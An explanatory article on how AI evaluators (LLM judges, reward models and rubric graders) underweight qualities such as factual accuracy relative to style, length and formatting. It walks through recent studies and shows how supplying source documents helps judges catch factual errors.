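# Which Qualities of a Response AI Evaluators Underweight

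## What does an AI evaluator do, and what counts as underweighting?

An AI evaluator is a model that scores responses to a request or picks the better of two. Both the evaluator and the model that wrote the responses are usually large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to write by training on large amounts of text. Developers use evaluators to measure models, by having them grade thousands of answers and publishing the average score. They also use evaluators in training, where the scores become the reward that another model learns to increase. If an evaluator gives too little credit for a quality such as factual accuracy, inaccurate models get higher averages than they should, and training does little to make the next model more accurate.

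AI evaluators are attractive because they cost less than expert graders. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 medical studies that used LLMs as graders. It describes expert annotation as still the gold standard, but slow and expensive enough to limit how much researchers can evaluate. Older automatic metrics are cheap, but they measure overlap in wording with a reference text, which reveals little about whether the medical content is correct.

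### Three forms of evaluator

A judge is an LLM that a developer instructs in ordinary language to grade responses. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) prints a typical prompt, which contains the user's instruction, two responses labelled A and B, and a request to propose a rubric and decide which response is better. The prompt supplies no correct answer or source documents, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. Across different set-ups, Li and colleagues found judges scoring a single text against a rubric, comparing two candidates, checking a text against a reference, and assigning a safety label.

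A reward model takes a request and one response and outputs a single numerical score, with no explanation. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one, until the preferred response tends to get the higher score. The reward model learns what the score should depend on from these marked pairs rather than from written criteria, so it also learns any habits of the people or models that marked them.

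A rubric grader is a judge that works through a list of criteria. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write long research answers, gives each question its own list, and each criterion its own weight. In the simplest version the score is a weighted sum:

S = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_K c_K

Here c₁ is the credit that the grader gives on the first criterion and w₁ is that criterion's weight. An LLM often writes the criteria. The prompt in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) tells the rubric-writing model to make each item a single pass-or-fail criterion specific to the request, and to avoid vague words such as "good". *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that mid-sized models often struggle with complex instructions and with output that has many fields, so it trains its grader to apply the criteria before using it to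 train other models.

| Form | What it receives | What it returns | Where its priorities come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | The request, one or two responses, grading instructions | A written verdict, often with reasons | The instructions and the model's own habits |
| Reward model | The request and one response | One number | The preference data |
| Rubric grader | The request, one response, a list of weighted criteria | Credit on each criterion, which a formula adds up | The criteria and their weights |

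Laboratories don't use these names consistently. Many use "generative reward model" for an LLM that writes out an evaluation during training. Such a model functions as a judge, sometimes with a rubric, because it reads text and writes an evaluation, which the trainers convert into a reward.

### How model graders entered training

In December 2022 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compared pairs of responses against written principles. The model's choices replaced people's in the training for harmlessness. LLM judges became a standard measuring tool a year later. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits two projects from 2023, MT-Bench and G-Eval, with establishing LLMs as useful evaluators. The models that did the grading then are long out of date.

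The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, says that fixed rules supply the reward where software can check the answer, as in many reasoning tasks. Generative reward models grade general-purpose tasks, and Moonshot also uses them in addition to the checked rewards for coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents or other artifacts. The qualities they score include helpfulness, relevance to the context, an appropriate level of detail, the look of the finished artifact and strict instruction following. Factual accuracy is not among the examples, though Moonshot does not present the list as complete.

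*DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of engineering notes on the DeepSeek-V4 model, reports that at DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, the model being trained also acts as the grader on tasks that are hard to verify. It therefore grades responses with the same knowledge it uses to write them.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the values it wants the model to have. The company said that Claude itself uses the document to produce training data, including "rankings of possible responses", for later versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions both LLM graders and fixed checks in reinforcement learning. Anthropic still pays people on outside platforms to choose between responses. Besides this graded training, it aligns Claude with synthetic documents that reflect the constitution and with example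 answers to difficult questions.

Moonshot and, according to the notes, DeepSeek use model graders mainly for answers that are hard to check by other means. This is sensible engineering, but it means the graders' mistakes occur where they are hardest to notice.

### One pass of RLAIF

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a model, called the policy, on an AI evaluator's judgments instead of people's. Suppose the policy writes four responses to the same request, and the evaluator scores them 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The training program subtracts the mean, 0.5, from each score, which leaves +0.3, +0.1, 0 and −0.4. It then adjusts the policy to make responses with positive numbers more probable and those with negative numbers less probable, in proportion to the size of the number. The program repeats this for many requests. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* describes this comparison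 with the mean, together with limits on how far the policy may drift in an update.

If the response that scored 0.8 contains an invented date that the evaluator missed, the update makes the whole response more probable, including the date. The policy learns only from differences between scores, so if two of the four responses differ only in a property that the evaluator ignores, they get the same score and training favours neither.

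### Underweighting relative to what?

An evaluator underweights a property when a change in that property affects its verdict less than it should. A reference standard outside the evaluator determines how much the verdict should change. This standard may be ground truth, expert judgment or stated criteria. If pharmacists would reject any answer with a wrong dose, and a judge takes off only one point out of ten, the judge underweights dose accuracy relative to the pharmacists.

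Whether a judge underweights a quality can depend on the standard used to assess the judge. Anthropic (2026) tests political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite political sides. Another Claude model grades the answers on whether the two are similar in depth and quality, whether they acknowledge other points of view, and whether Claude refused. A judge that overlooked the same factual error in both answers would have applied those criteria correctly, but it would have missed something important if the standard were ground truth.

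Reasonable people also differ about what makes an answer good. Cao and colleagues collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets and had 21 LLM judges compare them, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity and correctness. In one case, about a home workout, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which response was better. Yet all 19 found response B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer on insight found A more insightful. The judges agreed on these qualities but weighed them differently. Seven human raters showed the same pattern on 21 cases chosen because the models disagreed, agreeing with each other on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of overall choices. Hand-picked cases like these cannot show how common this is, but they do show that a judge can disagree with one person's verdict without having missed or underweighted anything.

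The datasets that researchers use as standards also differ from one another. The preferred response tends to be the more verbose one in Nectar, whose labels come from AI models, and the less verbose one in PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from benchmarks. A judge with a mild preference for long answers could therefore look too strict about length on Nectar and too lenient on PPE Best-of-K.

The claim that evaluators underweight a quality is strongest when evidence can show whether a response has that quality. For example, researchers can check whether an oven temperature or a drug dose is correct. They can also check whether the confidence stated in responses matches how often those responses are right, but whether a response is cautious enough is partly a matter of taste.

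Labels made by other models deserve particular suspicion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* trains its grader to match the median credit that several leading models gave on each criterion. The median removes the random errors of any single model but not an error that most of them share, so a grader that reproduces the shared error will look accurate. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats both test scores and training rewards as proxies and calls for comparing them with an independently measured target, which a label from a similar model hardly is.

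### Three causes of one bad verdict

Suppose someone asks for an American cake recipe in metric units. The original calls for 350°F, which is about 177°C, and most cooks would round it to 180°C. Response A sets everything out in a neat table, adds storage tips, and gives the oven temperature as 220°C. Response B is a plain list that gives it as 180°C. The evaluator picks A, even though B is better for anyone who wants to eat the cake, because at 220°C the outside is likely to burn before the middle sets.

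It may have done so because of a detection failure, meaning that it could not tell which temperature was correct. Perhaps it skipped the conversion or got it wrong, and both figures looked plausible.

Alternatively, the judge may be able to identify the correct temperature. It picks B when asked which response has the temperature right, but picks A when asked which is better, because it gives more weight to the table and the storage tips. This is a weighting failure, and a calculator will not help, since the judge already has the right figure.

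The third possibility is that the rubric has criteria for metric units, correctly ordered steps and a friendly tone, but none for correct conversions. A grader can apply that rubric correctly and still prefer A. This is a specification failure, and whoever wrote the rubric is at fault.

Cao and colleagues make a distinction similar to the one between detection and weighting. They call a judge's comparisons on single attributes "perception" and the importance it gives each attribute "prioritization", and they collect the attribute comparisons separately from the overall verdicts. The direct question about the oven does this on a small scale. However, the question draws attention to the temperature, so a judge may do the conversion when asked and skip it when choosing a winner. This still counts as a weighting failure, because the judge can tell the difference, but a prompt that tells the judge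 to check every number might fix it.

The line between a faulty specification and underweighting is also blurred. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* prompts the judge to propose its own rubric. If that rubric leaves out accuracy, the judge itself has written the faulty specification, so the omission reflects the judge's priorities as much as its instructions.

### A model with two weights

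Cao and colleagues describe each judge's choices with a logistic model, a standard formula that turns weighted differences into a probability. A version with only two properties is enough to show how underweighting works:

P(A wins) = σ(w_style·Δstyle + w_accuracy·Δaccuracy)

Δstyle is how much better A is than B in style, and Δaccuracy is the same for accuracy. Each is negative when A is worse. The two w's are the weights. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total into a probability. A total of zero gives 50%, and larger totals give higher probabilities.

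Suppose A is the handsome cake recipe, which is one unit better in style and one unit worse in accuracy. An evaluator with a weight of 1.5 on style and 0.5 on accuracy gets a total of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so it prefers A with probability σ(1), or 73%. With the weights swapped, the total is −1 and the probability is 27%. If we treat the swapped weights as the reference standard, we can express each of the three failures as a change in the formula.

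| Evaluator | Total | A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Reference standard: style 0.5, accuracy 1.5 | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 | 27% |
| Weighting failure: style 1.5, accuracy 0.5 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 | 73% |
| Detection failure: reference weights, but the evaluator sees no difference in accuracy | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 62% |
| Specification failure: style 0.5, no accuracy term | 0.5 | 62% |

The detection failure and the specification failure produce the same number, so an investigator couldn't tell them apart from verdicts on pairs like this one, however many they collected. The investigator would have to read the rubric or question the evaluator about the temperature.

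The formula also shows how an evaluator can pass an easy test and fail a harder one. The easy test is a matched pair, two responses that are the same except for one deliberately changed property, in this case accuracy. The evaluator with the low accuracy weight picks the accurate response σ(0.5) = 62% of the time, compared with 82% under the reference standard, so it does prefer accuracy when all else is equal, but less strongly. In the harder test, the inaccurate response has the better style, and the same evaluator picks it 73% of the time. This evaluator gives one unit of style as much weight as three units of accuracy, while the reference standard gives it only as much as a third of a unit.

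Real judges are more complicated than a sum with fixed weights. Cao and colleagues fit 87 weights per judge, but they caution that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation. A judge may also weigh the same attribute differently from one request to the next, or let one attribute change the importance of another. The same can be true of the reference standard. Most cooks would reject a recipe with the wrong oven temperature however good its table looks, and a fixed weight in a sum can't represent that kind of veto.

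## Which properties decide an evaluator's overall verdict?

The cake example used made-up weights. To estimate a real judge's weights, researchers compare its overall verdicts with its scores on separate qualities, or change one quality in a response and measure how much the score moves. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) did both and concluded that judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. The judges they tested are now obsolete, but the weaknesses in their method also matter for interpreting newer results.

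### Five criteria and one verdict

The team used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 requests on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. They rewrote the prompt so that the judge had to compare the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before naming an overall winner. The prompt defined the criteria but did not rank them by importance. The four judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

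Feuer and colleagues then correlated the models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. These are the averages over the four judges:

| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
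| Conciseness | 0.114 |

In the second experiment, the researchers produced several altered versions of the answers from the top-scoring model, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, making the same kind of change to every answer in a version. GPT-4o mini then graded each version. For one, the researchers changed an important fact in each answer by hand. GPT-4o mini wrote the others, with instructions to change only the style. The model lost 13% of its original score with the factual errors, 8% with bland, repetitive wording, 63% with compression and 96% with a sarcastic tone.

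These changes differ in size as well as in kind. In a sample answer about building a chatbot, the wrong version differs from the original in a single sentence, which tells the reader to format the data inconsistently. The sarcastic version is rude throughout. Compression also removed content, because the prompt told GPT-4o mini to cut helpful tips and code comments. The experiment therefore can't show how much weight the judge gives facts relative to tone. Even so, 13% is a small penalty for answers that each contain a planted error. The overall score also doesn't show whether the judge missed the errors or noticed them and let them pass.

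Adding references made a model's answers look more authoritative, but its score fell by nearly half, and the judge often called the citations unnecessary.

The judge's overall scores also did not track results on tests with known answers. One Llama model's overall score rose from 18.0 to 40.8 after preference optimisation, a training stage that uses pairs of better and worse answers. Its average on safety tests rose from 43.9 to 48.9, so the higher score had some justification. But its average on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8, which the judge's score did not reflect.

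### A style score can follow from the verdict

The correlation of 0.999 between style ratings and the verdict could arise because style decides the verdict, or equally because a judge's general preference for one answer raises its ratings of that answer on everything, including style. Psychologists call the second pattern a halo effect. It could easily happen here because the prompt had the judge rate all five criteria and give the verdict in one reply.

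The prompt's definition of style gives a reason to suspect a halo effect. It asked for varied, creative and conversational writing, without long lists or generic introductions. Yet the judges ranked a small fine-tuned model above GPT-4, and Feuer and colleagues describe the small model's answers as "verbose, didactic, blandly polite". If style scores followed overall scores almost perfectly, this model must also have scored well on style, despite writing in a way the prompt told the judges to mark down.

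The same conclusion is supported by the paper's factor analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying scores that could account for many observed ones. In 12,000 sets of ratings by GPT-4o, correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on one common factor, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Correctness also had a loading of 0.57 on a second factor, so GPT-4o did separate it from the others to some extent. Safety was almost unrelated to the other three.

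In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) used the same benchmark and criteria with GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, as judges. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. When criteria are this closely correlated, each will correlate with the verdict, whichever one decides it. Some of the correlation may reflect real differences in quality, because the graded models ranged from GPT-4 down to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that is probably worse on every criterion.

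Scoring the criteria one at a time changed the raw scores a great deal but left the ranking of the models largely the same. The overlap therefore doesn't come only from putting all five criteria in one prompt. A judge asked only about style may still answer from its general impression of the response.

Averaging can also hide how much of the variation in individual verdicts the criteria leave unexplained. Arena-Hard-Auto turns thousands of verdicts into one score per model, using a statistical method similar to the Elo ratings in chess. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the five criteria explained about 74% of the variation in individual verdicts but more than 99% of the variation in model scores. With DeepSeek-R1-32B as the judge, they left 71% of the variation in individual verdicts unexplained when it reasoned first, and up to 90% when it did not. The correlations from 2024 also compared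 whole models, so they are weak evidence of what decides a single verdict. The altered-response test is better evidence, because the researchers controlled what differed between the answers.

### Weights fitted to individual verdicts

Cao and colleagues avoid several of these problems in JudgeProfile. They asked their 21 judges about each of the 87 attributes in a separate call, then repeated the question with the responses in the opposite order, for a total of 182.7 million calls. They kept an answer only if the judge named the same response both times.

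They then fitted a longer version of the cake formula to each judge's individual verdicts:

P(A wins) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is +1 if the judge consistently finds more of that attribute in response A, −1 if it consistently finds more in B, and 0 if it gives no consistent answer. The term b captures any tendency to choose A regardless of content. The fitted weights are those that best reproduce the judge's own choices. The formula correctly predicted about 82% of the choices that were not used to fit it. Weights fitted separately to two halves of the data were very similar for the same judge, but weights differed considerably between judges.

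The judges mostly agreed on how the responses differed, even when they chose different winners. Cao and colleagues call this "hidden consensus". Pairs of judges that chose different winners agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% for pairs that chose the same winner. These figures exclude the two smallest of the 21 judges because they picked the response shown second about 80% of the time. With those two included, agreement between judges that chose different winners was 83.6%.

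Differences in how judges weight attributes account for part of the remaining disagreement. When two judges had consistent answers on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on every one, they still chose different winners in 14.5% of cases. Differences that the 87 attributes don't capture, or random variation, could explain some of these cases.

The consensus depends on discarding answers that change with the order of presentation. When the researchers used only one order, agreement on attributes fell to 76.5%, almost the same as the 76.7% agreement on the winner. Judges agree much more about differences that are clear enough to produce the same answer in either order.

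The following figures cover all 21 judges. The researchers scaled the weights so that the average attribute has a size of 1.

| Attribute | Average size of weight | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement when winners differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 5.37 | 92.1% | 91.5% |
| Final-answer correctness | 3.94 | 88.1% | 66.0% |
| Hallucination rate | 2.30 | 89.0% | 89.2% |
| Conciseness | 1.29 | 76.8% | 76.6% |
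| Factual accuracy | 1.15 | 83.0% | 64.2% |
| Acknowledgement of limitations | 1.04 | 93.2% | 92.9% |
| Verbosity | 0.80 | 93.2% | 92.5% |
| Assertiveness | 0.64 | 86.4% | 85.0% |
| Formatting | 0.41 | 85.3% | 84.5% |

The sizes have no plus or minus sign, so the 0.80 for verbosity could come from judges that reward long answers, judges that penalise them, or a mixture. The same applies to assertiveness and to acknowledging limitations. Cao and colleagues also give signed averages over 19 judges for a few attributes, and these have the signs one would hope for: +4.29 for final-answer correctness, −5.71 for harmfulness and −2.24 for hallucination rate (how much a response invents).

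These results are very different from those of 2024. The eleven correctness attributes have an average weight of 1.61, compared with 0.70 for the ten style attributes. However, many of the 87 attributes overlap. A longer answer usually has more detail, depth, breadth and elaboration as well as more words, and each of these has its own weight. The verbosity weight measures the effect of extra words when all other attributes stay the same, so a small weight doesn't mean that long answers have no advantage. Factual accuracy likewise overlaps with final-answer correctness and hallucination rate, so its weight of 1.15 probably understates how much accuracy counts.

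Judges also differ in ways the averages don't show. When the researchers fitted every judge to the same attribute readings, formatting had the largest positive weight for Mistral-Small-24B, while factual accuracy was among the top three for Muse-Glimmer-30B.

### Do judges value accuracy but fail to detect it?

If recent judges give correctness this much weight, their mistakes about facts may come mainly from failing to detect errors. The agreement figures seem to support this. Judges that choose different winners agree on which response is more verbose in 92.5% of comparisons, but on which is more factually accurate in only 64.2%, where random guessing would give 50%.

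But a heavy weight on accuracy would lower this figure. Two judges that weigh accuracy heavily, and agree about which response is more accurate, will usually choose the same winner. The comparison includes only split verdicts, so it leaves out most of these cases and overrepresents those in which the judges disagree about accuracy. Over all pairs, judges agree on factual accuracy 83.0% of the time. That is still ten points below their agreement on verbosity, so accuracy does seem harder to judge, but the gap is much smaller than it is among split verdicts.

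A halo could also inflate the weights on correctness, if a judge tends to call whichever response it likes the more correct one. Cao and colleagues refitted the weights after replacing each judge's own attribute readings with the majority reading of 19 judges. The weight on final-answer correctness fell from 4.29 to 3.26 but was still among the largest. A halo specific to one judge can't explain why it stayed that large, though an impression that most judges share could.

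Another of their experiments swapped attribute readings and weights between judges. Replacing each judge's readings with those of Qwen3.5-27B, while keeping the judge's own weights, cut prediction accuracy from 82.2% to 73.9%. Replacing only the weights cut it to 79.9%. The attributes a judge detects therefore mattered more in this test than the weights it gives them, although the researchers warn that the two swaps are not equally large changes.

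Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that they are right. They agree on hallucination rate about 89% of the time and weigh it heavily. But choosing the response that the typical judge thinks has fewer hallucinations matches the datasets' own labels only about 55% of the time, compared with 79% when choosing by final-answer correctness. Either the people and models that labelled the data cared little about invented facts, or the judges make the same mistakes about which response contains them.

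### Changing the weights

As a more practical test, Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute readings fixed and fitted new weights for each dataset, using the labels on three quarters of the pairs. On the remaining quarter, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. The readings evidently captured useful differences that the judges' verdicts did not reflect.

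The largest gain, from 65% to 94% agreement on RM-Bench, should be discounted. In the pairs the researchers used, the response marked as better is always plain and the worse one is elaborate and heavily formatted, so a formula can score well on those pairs by learning to choose the plainer response. Without RM-Bench, the average gain is 3.99 points, with 4.98 on the eleven datasets whose labels record preferences and only 1.82 on the five other benchmarks.

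Reweighting lowered average agreement on JudgeBench, which includes comparisons based on correctness, from 73.2% to 70.9%. It should have raised agreement there if judges routinely recognised the right answer but gave it too little weight. The effect was opposite for strong and weak judges. Kimi-K3 chose the right response 93.5% of the time before reweighting and 80.5% after. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, an older and weaker judge, improved from 60.4% to 75.3%.

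For the weaker judge, this looks like a weighting failure, since its attribute readings supported better choices than the ones it made. But the researchers counted an unreadable verdict as an error, so the gain may partly come from replies in which the judge failed to name a winner. They also had only 463 JudgeBench pairs for fitting 87 weights, and 154 for testing them. The losses among strong judges may only show that a simple sum, fitted to so few examples, is a poor substitute for a good judge's full reasoning.

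The strongest recent judges probably already give correctness heavy weight, and make more mistakes by failing to recognise it than by underweighting it. Research on factual errors has begun to identify why they fail to recognise it. Underweighting is more plausible in older and smaller judges. The distinction matters in practice because developers still use small judges, which are cheap.

Developers can't correct a judge's weights just by listing what matters. When Cao and colleagues put the six most important attributes for each dataset into a rubric, four judges improved by 1.2 to 3.0 points. But Qwen3.5-4B's fitted weights moved further from the target even though its choices improved. A rubric lists the criteria but leaves the judge to decide how much each one counts, as the five-criteria prompt did in 2024.

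### Length and formatting

Longer responses often win, but they also often contain more. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that four judges chose the longer of two summaries in about 74% of the pairs they decided, though the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Those extra words may have included a point that the shorter summary lacked. In spoken dialogue, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a length bias of 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for people, so human listeners share some of the preference.

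*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from content with two kinds of comparison. One pairs the original response with a longer version that adds mostly filler, and the other pairs it with a truncated version. A judge that favours length will choose the longer response both times, whereas a judge that favours quality will reject the filler and still prefer the complete answer. Claude came closest to the second pattern. Its bias towards the padded response was −0.12, a mild penalty for filler, and it preferred the complete answer to the truncated one 96% of the time.

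*Reliability without Validity* (2026) also found little of the old preference for longer responses. Its measure of verbosity bias was below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench and was highest for GPT-4o mini, one of the older judges. The measurement used one rubric and one definition of length difference, and the paper warns against assuming that the bias has disappeared elsewhere.

Some reward models are now biased toward concise responses instead of long ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using rewrites that made a solution two or three times longer without changing its answer. Four of the five were better at choosing the correct solution when it was the concise one. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, accuracy was 81.2% when the correct solution was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. The fifth, a DeBERTa model, still favored length, with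 an accuracy of 49.5% when the correct solution was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose.

A reward model could learn to favour or avoid longer responses depending on its training data, and neither preference has much to do with whether an answer is right. Cao and colleagues found that choosing the more verbose response matches 79% of the labels in Nectar but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K.

A preference for more informative answers can also go unnoticed because those answers are usually the right choice. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) finds that judges comparing answers to questions about images tend to favour the more informative one, even when the image contradicts it. In the original test data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in only 32% of cases, and judges scored above 65%. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, the same judges' accuracy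 dropped to slightly above chance.

The RM-Bench pairs are a hard test of formatting for the same reason, since preferring the more elaborate response always leads to the wrong choice. Before any reweighting, Kimi-K3 chose the plain, better response in 83.6% of pairs and Mistral-Small-24B in only 29.7%. Google's Gemma-3-27B chose it in 46.9%, and its successor Gemma-4-31B in 81.5%. Progress has been uneven, however, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another model from 2026, chose it in only 62.6%.

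As with the cake recipes, a judge that chooses the elaborate response may have missed the error and had only style to compare, so its choice does not necessarily mean that it overweights formatting. Mistral-Small-24B, however, probably does overweight it, given the large weight it places on formatting.

### Persuasive writing about scientific ideas

Research proposals are hard to judge because a judge can't look up whether an untested idea will work. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, SciStyleBench, from 600 ideas in published machine-learning papers. They used another language model to write 15 variants of each idea. Some variants changed only the presentation, such as by adding grand claims, confident wording or an emphasis on novelty. Others removed the substance, introduced a logical flaw or added useful detail. The most deceptive variants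 combined a hollow or flawed idea with impressive language.

Six judges scored the variants for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. They did so with no background literature, with papers from the same field, and with papers retrieved for the particular idea. Ji and colleagues then calculated three measures:

- The style bias index is the average difference, in score points, between a restyled idea and a simple paraphrase of it. Lower is better.
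- The substance recognition rate is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the idea with better substance higher.
- The adversarial win rate is the share of pairs in which a strong idea in plain language beats a weak idea in persuasive language.

Across four general-purpose judges and the three settings, the averages were 0.566, 50.4% and 55.4%. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, lowers these averages. Without background papers, it scored the plain strong idea above the packaged weak one in 1% of pairs. Leaving it out raises the average substance recognition rate to about 62% and the adversarial win rate to 70%. Even then, the other three judges failed to put the stronger idea first in 30% of the conflicts between substance and style.

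Some of these failures are ties. A judge gets credit only if it scores the stronger idea strictly higher, so a judge that gives most ideas the same score will do badly on both rates while appearing immune to style. OpenReviewer, a model trained for scientific reviewing, did this with papers from the same field. Its style bias index was only 0.078, but it never scored the better idea higher.

The style bias index also counts some score changes that a good judge should make. Style affected clarity scores most, with an average shift of 1.185 points, but a wordy rewrite may actually be less clear. Human annotators also found that only about 93% of the sampled rewrites preserved the scientific substance, and only 87.5% of those with the most hype did.

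Telling the judges to watch out for style barely helped. It raised the average substance recognition rate from 50.4% to 55.1% and the adversarial win rate from 55.4% to 57.1%, while the style bias index got slightly worse. A small model trained to identify each proposal's style and warn the judge about it worked much better, raising the two rates to 75.9% and 89.9%. Most of the improvement was in recognising substance. The style bias index fell only to 0.501, so the judges' scores still varied with writing style nearly as much as before.

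Even modest shifts can change which ideas a laboratory pursues. Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas and compared each restyled ranking with the plain one. Different ideas took 4.6% of the places in the top five and 15.9% of those in the top thirty.

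## Do evaluators catch factual errors?

A judge can assess the writing in a response just by reading it, but to check a fact, it also needs something to compare the fact with. This could be the source the response draws on, such as an article it summarises, or a reference answer, which is an answer already known to be correct. Without either, the judge can rely only on what it learned in training.

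In the cake example, a judge can catch the wrong oven temperature by redoing the conversion from 350°F. But if a response misquoted the original recipe as 375°F and converted that figure correctly, only a judge that had the recipe could catch the error. GPT-4o mini had no source to check answers against, which may similarly explain why it penalized those with one planted error only slightly.

### The same judge with and without the source

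Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much access to the source changes a judge's verdicts. They ran each judge on the same responses twice, once with the source and once without, and kept the rest of the prompt identical. The three judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

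One of their examples is a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system found three relevant passages but replied that it could not determine the cost from them, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge found nothing wrong with the reply in three separate runs without the passages, but when given them, it identified the contradiction and cited the range. The reply reads like a sensibly cautious answer, so its wording alone could not have revealed the error.

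The researchers then had the three judges decide whether 1,100 claims were supported. People had already labeled each claim by checking it against a document. The researchers scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone. Without the document, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. With it, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795.

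In a harder test, the judges had to quote the erroneous text in answers where people had marked the errors. Each judge was scored by F1, which combines recall (the share of the marked errors that it finds) with precision (the share of the errors it reports that are real). A perfect score is 1.

| Judge | F1 without the source | F1 with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
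| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

The best judge without the source did worse than the cheapest judge with it. A stronger model helped mainly when it had the source: Opus beat Gemini by 0.140 with the source and by 0.024 without it. Even 0.476 is a low score, although the measure is strict. It compares the judge's quotations with the marked text character by character, so a judge loses points for quoting a whole sentence when only two words are wrong.

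Judges without the source also raised many false alarms. They flagged 73–80% of the text in answers that contained no errors, while judges with the source flagged 25–57%. In a test on news summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 93% of the incorrect sentences without the article, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 31% of the correct sentences and a slightly smaller share of the incorrect ones.

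The increase in errors found when a judge has the source is less certain, because it depends on what counts as finding an error. When a small language model decided whether each complaint identified a marked error, the share found rose from 65% without the source to 91% with it. When any quotation that overlapped the marked text counted, the share was 95% without the source and 92% with it. A judge can score well under the second method by quoting almost everything, so this method probably overstates how many errors the judge finds without the source. The balanced accuracy and F1 figures avoid this problem because they use the datasets' own labels and scoring rules.

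Giving the judge the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents, perhaps because the judge could not find the relevant passages. For translations from English into German and Russian, supplying the source lowered the share of errors found by 7 to 11 percentage points.

Kumar and colleagues also made 83 testable predictions before the relevant runs. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the threshold set in advance and 50 went in the predicted direction. Their theory treats a judge as a regulator, like a thermostat, and most of its quantitative predictions failed. The predictions that held were mostly broad contrasts, such as the one between judges with and without the source. Those contrasts deserve more confidence than the theory or the exact size of any effect.

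The evaluator misses the error because it doesn't have the source. A rubric that gives accuracy more weight can't correct this, so the developer has to supply the source.

### Which evidence helps?

A judge can catch nearly as many factual errors when it sees only a small part of the source. Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It kept 98% of its full-source recall, but false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When the researchers instead gave it the full source with numbered sentences and required a citation for every error it reported, false alarms fell to 2.88 and recall hardly changed.

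Adding up to ten unrelated documents lowered the judge's recall by only 2 to 5 points, as long as the right source was there too. Replacing the right source with a wrong document did much more harm. The judge then raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one.

Reference answers are often easier to supply than sources because many benchmarks already include them. But when a judge checked news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the article removed much of the article's benefit. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 with the article alone to 0.618 with both, and false alarms rose from 31% to 70%. With only the reference summary, balanced accuracy was 0.552, no better than with neither.

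This is probably because two good summaries of an article can include different facts. If a response mentions a resignation that the reference summary leaves out, a judge that relies on the reference may mark the resignation as unsupported, even though the article reports it.

Reference answers worked much better for questions with a single correct answer. On 500 pairs of right and wrong answers, balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither aid, 0.852 with the background material and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of the advantage is trivial, since a correct answer often repeats the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the background material (85%).

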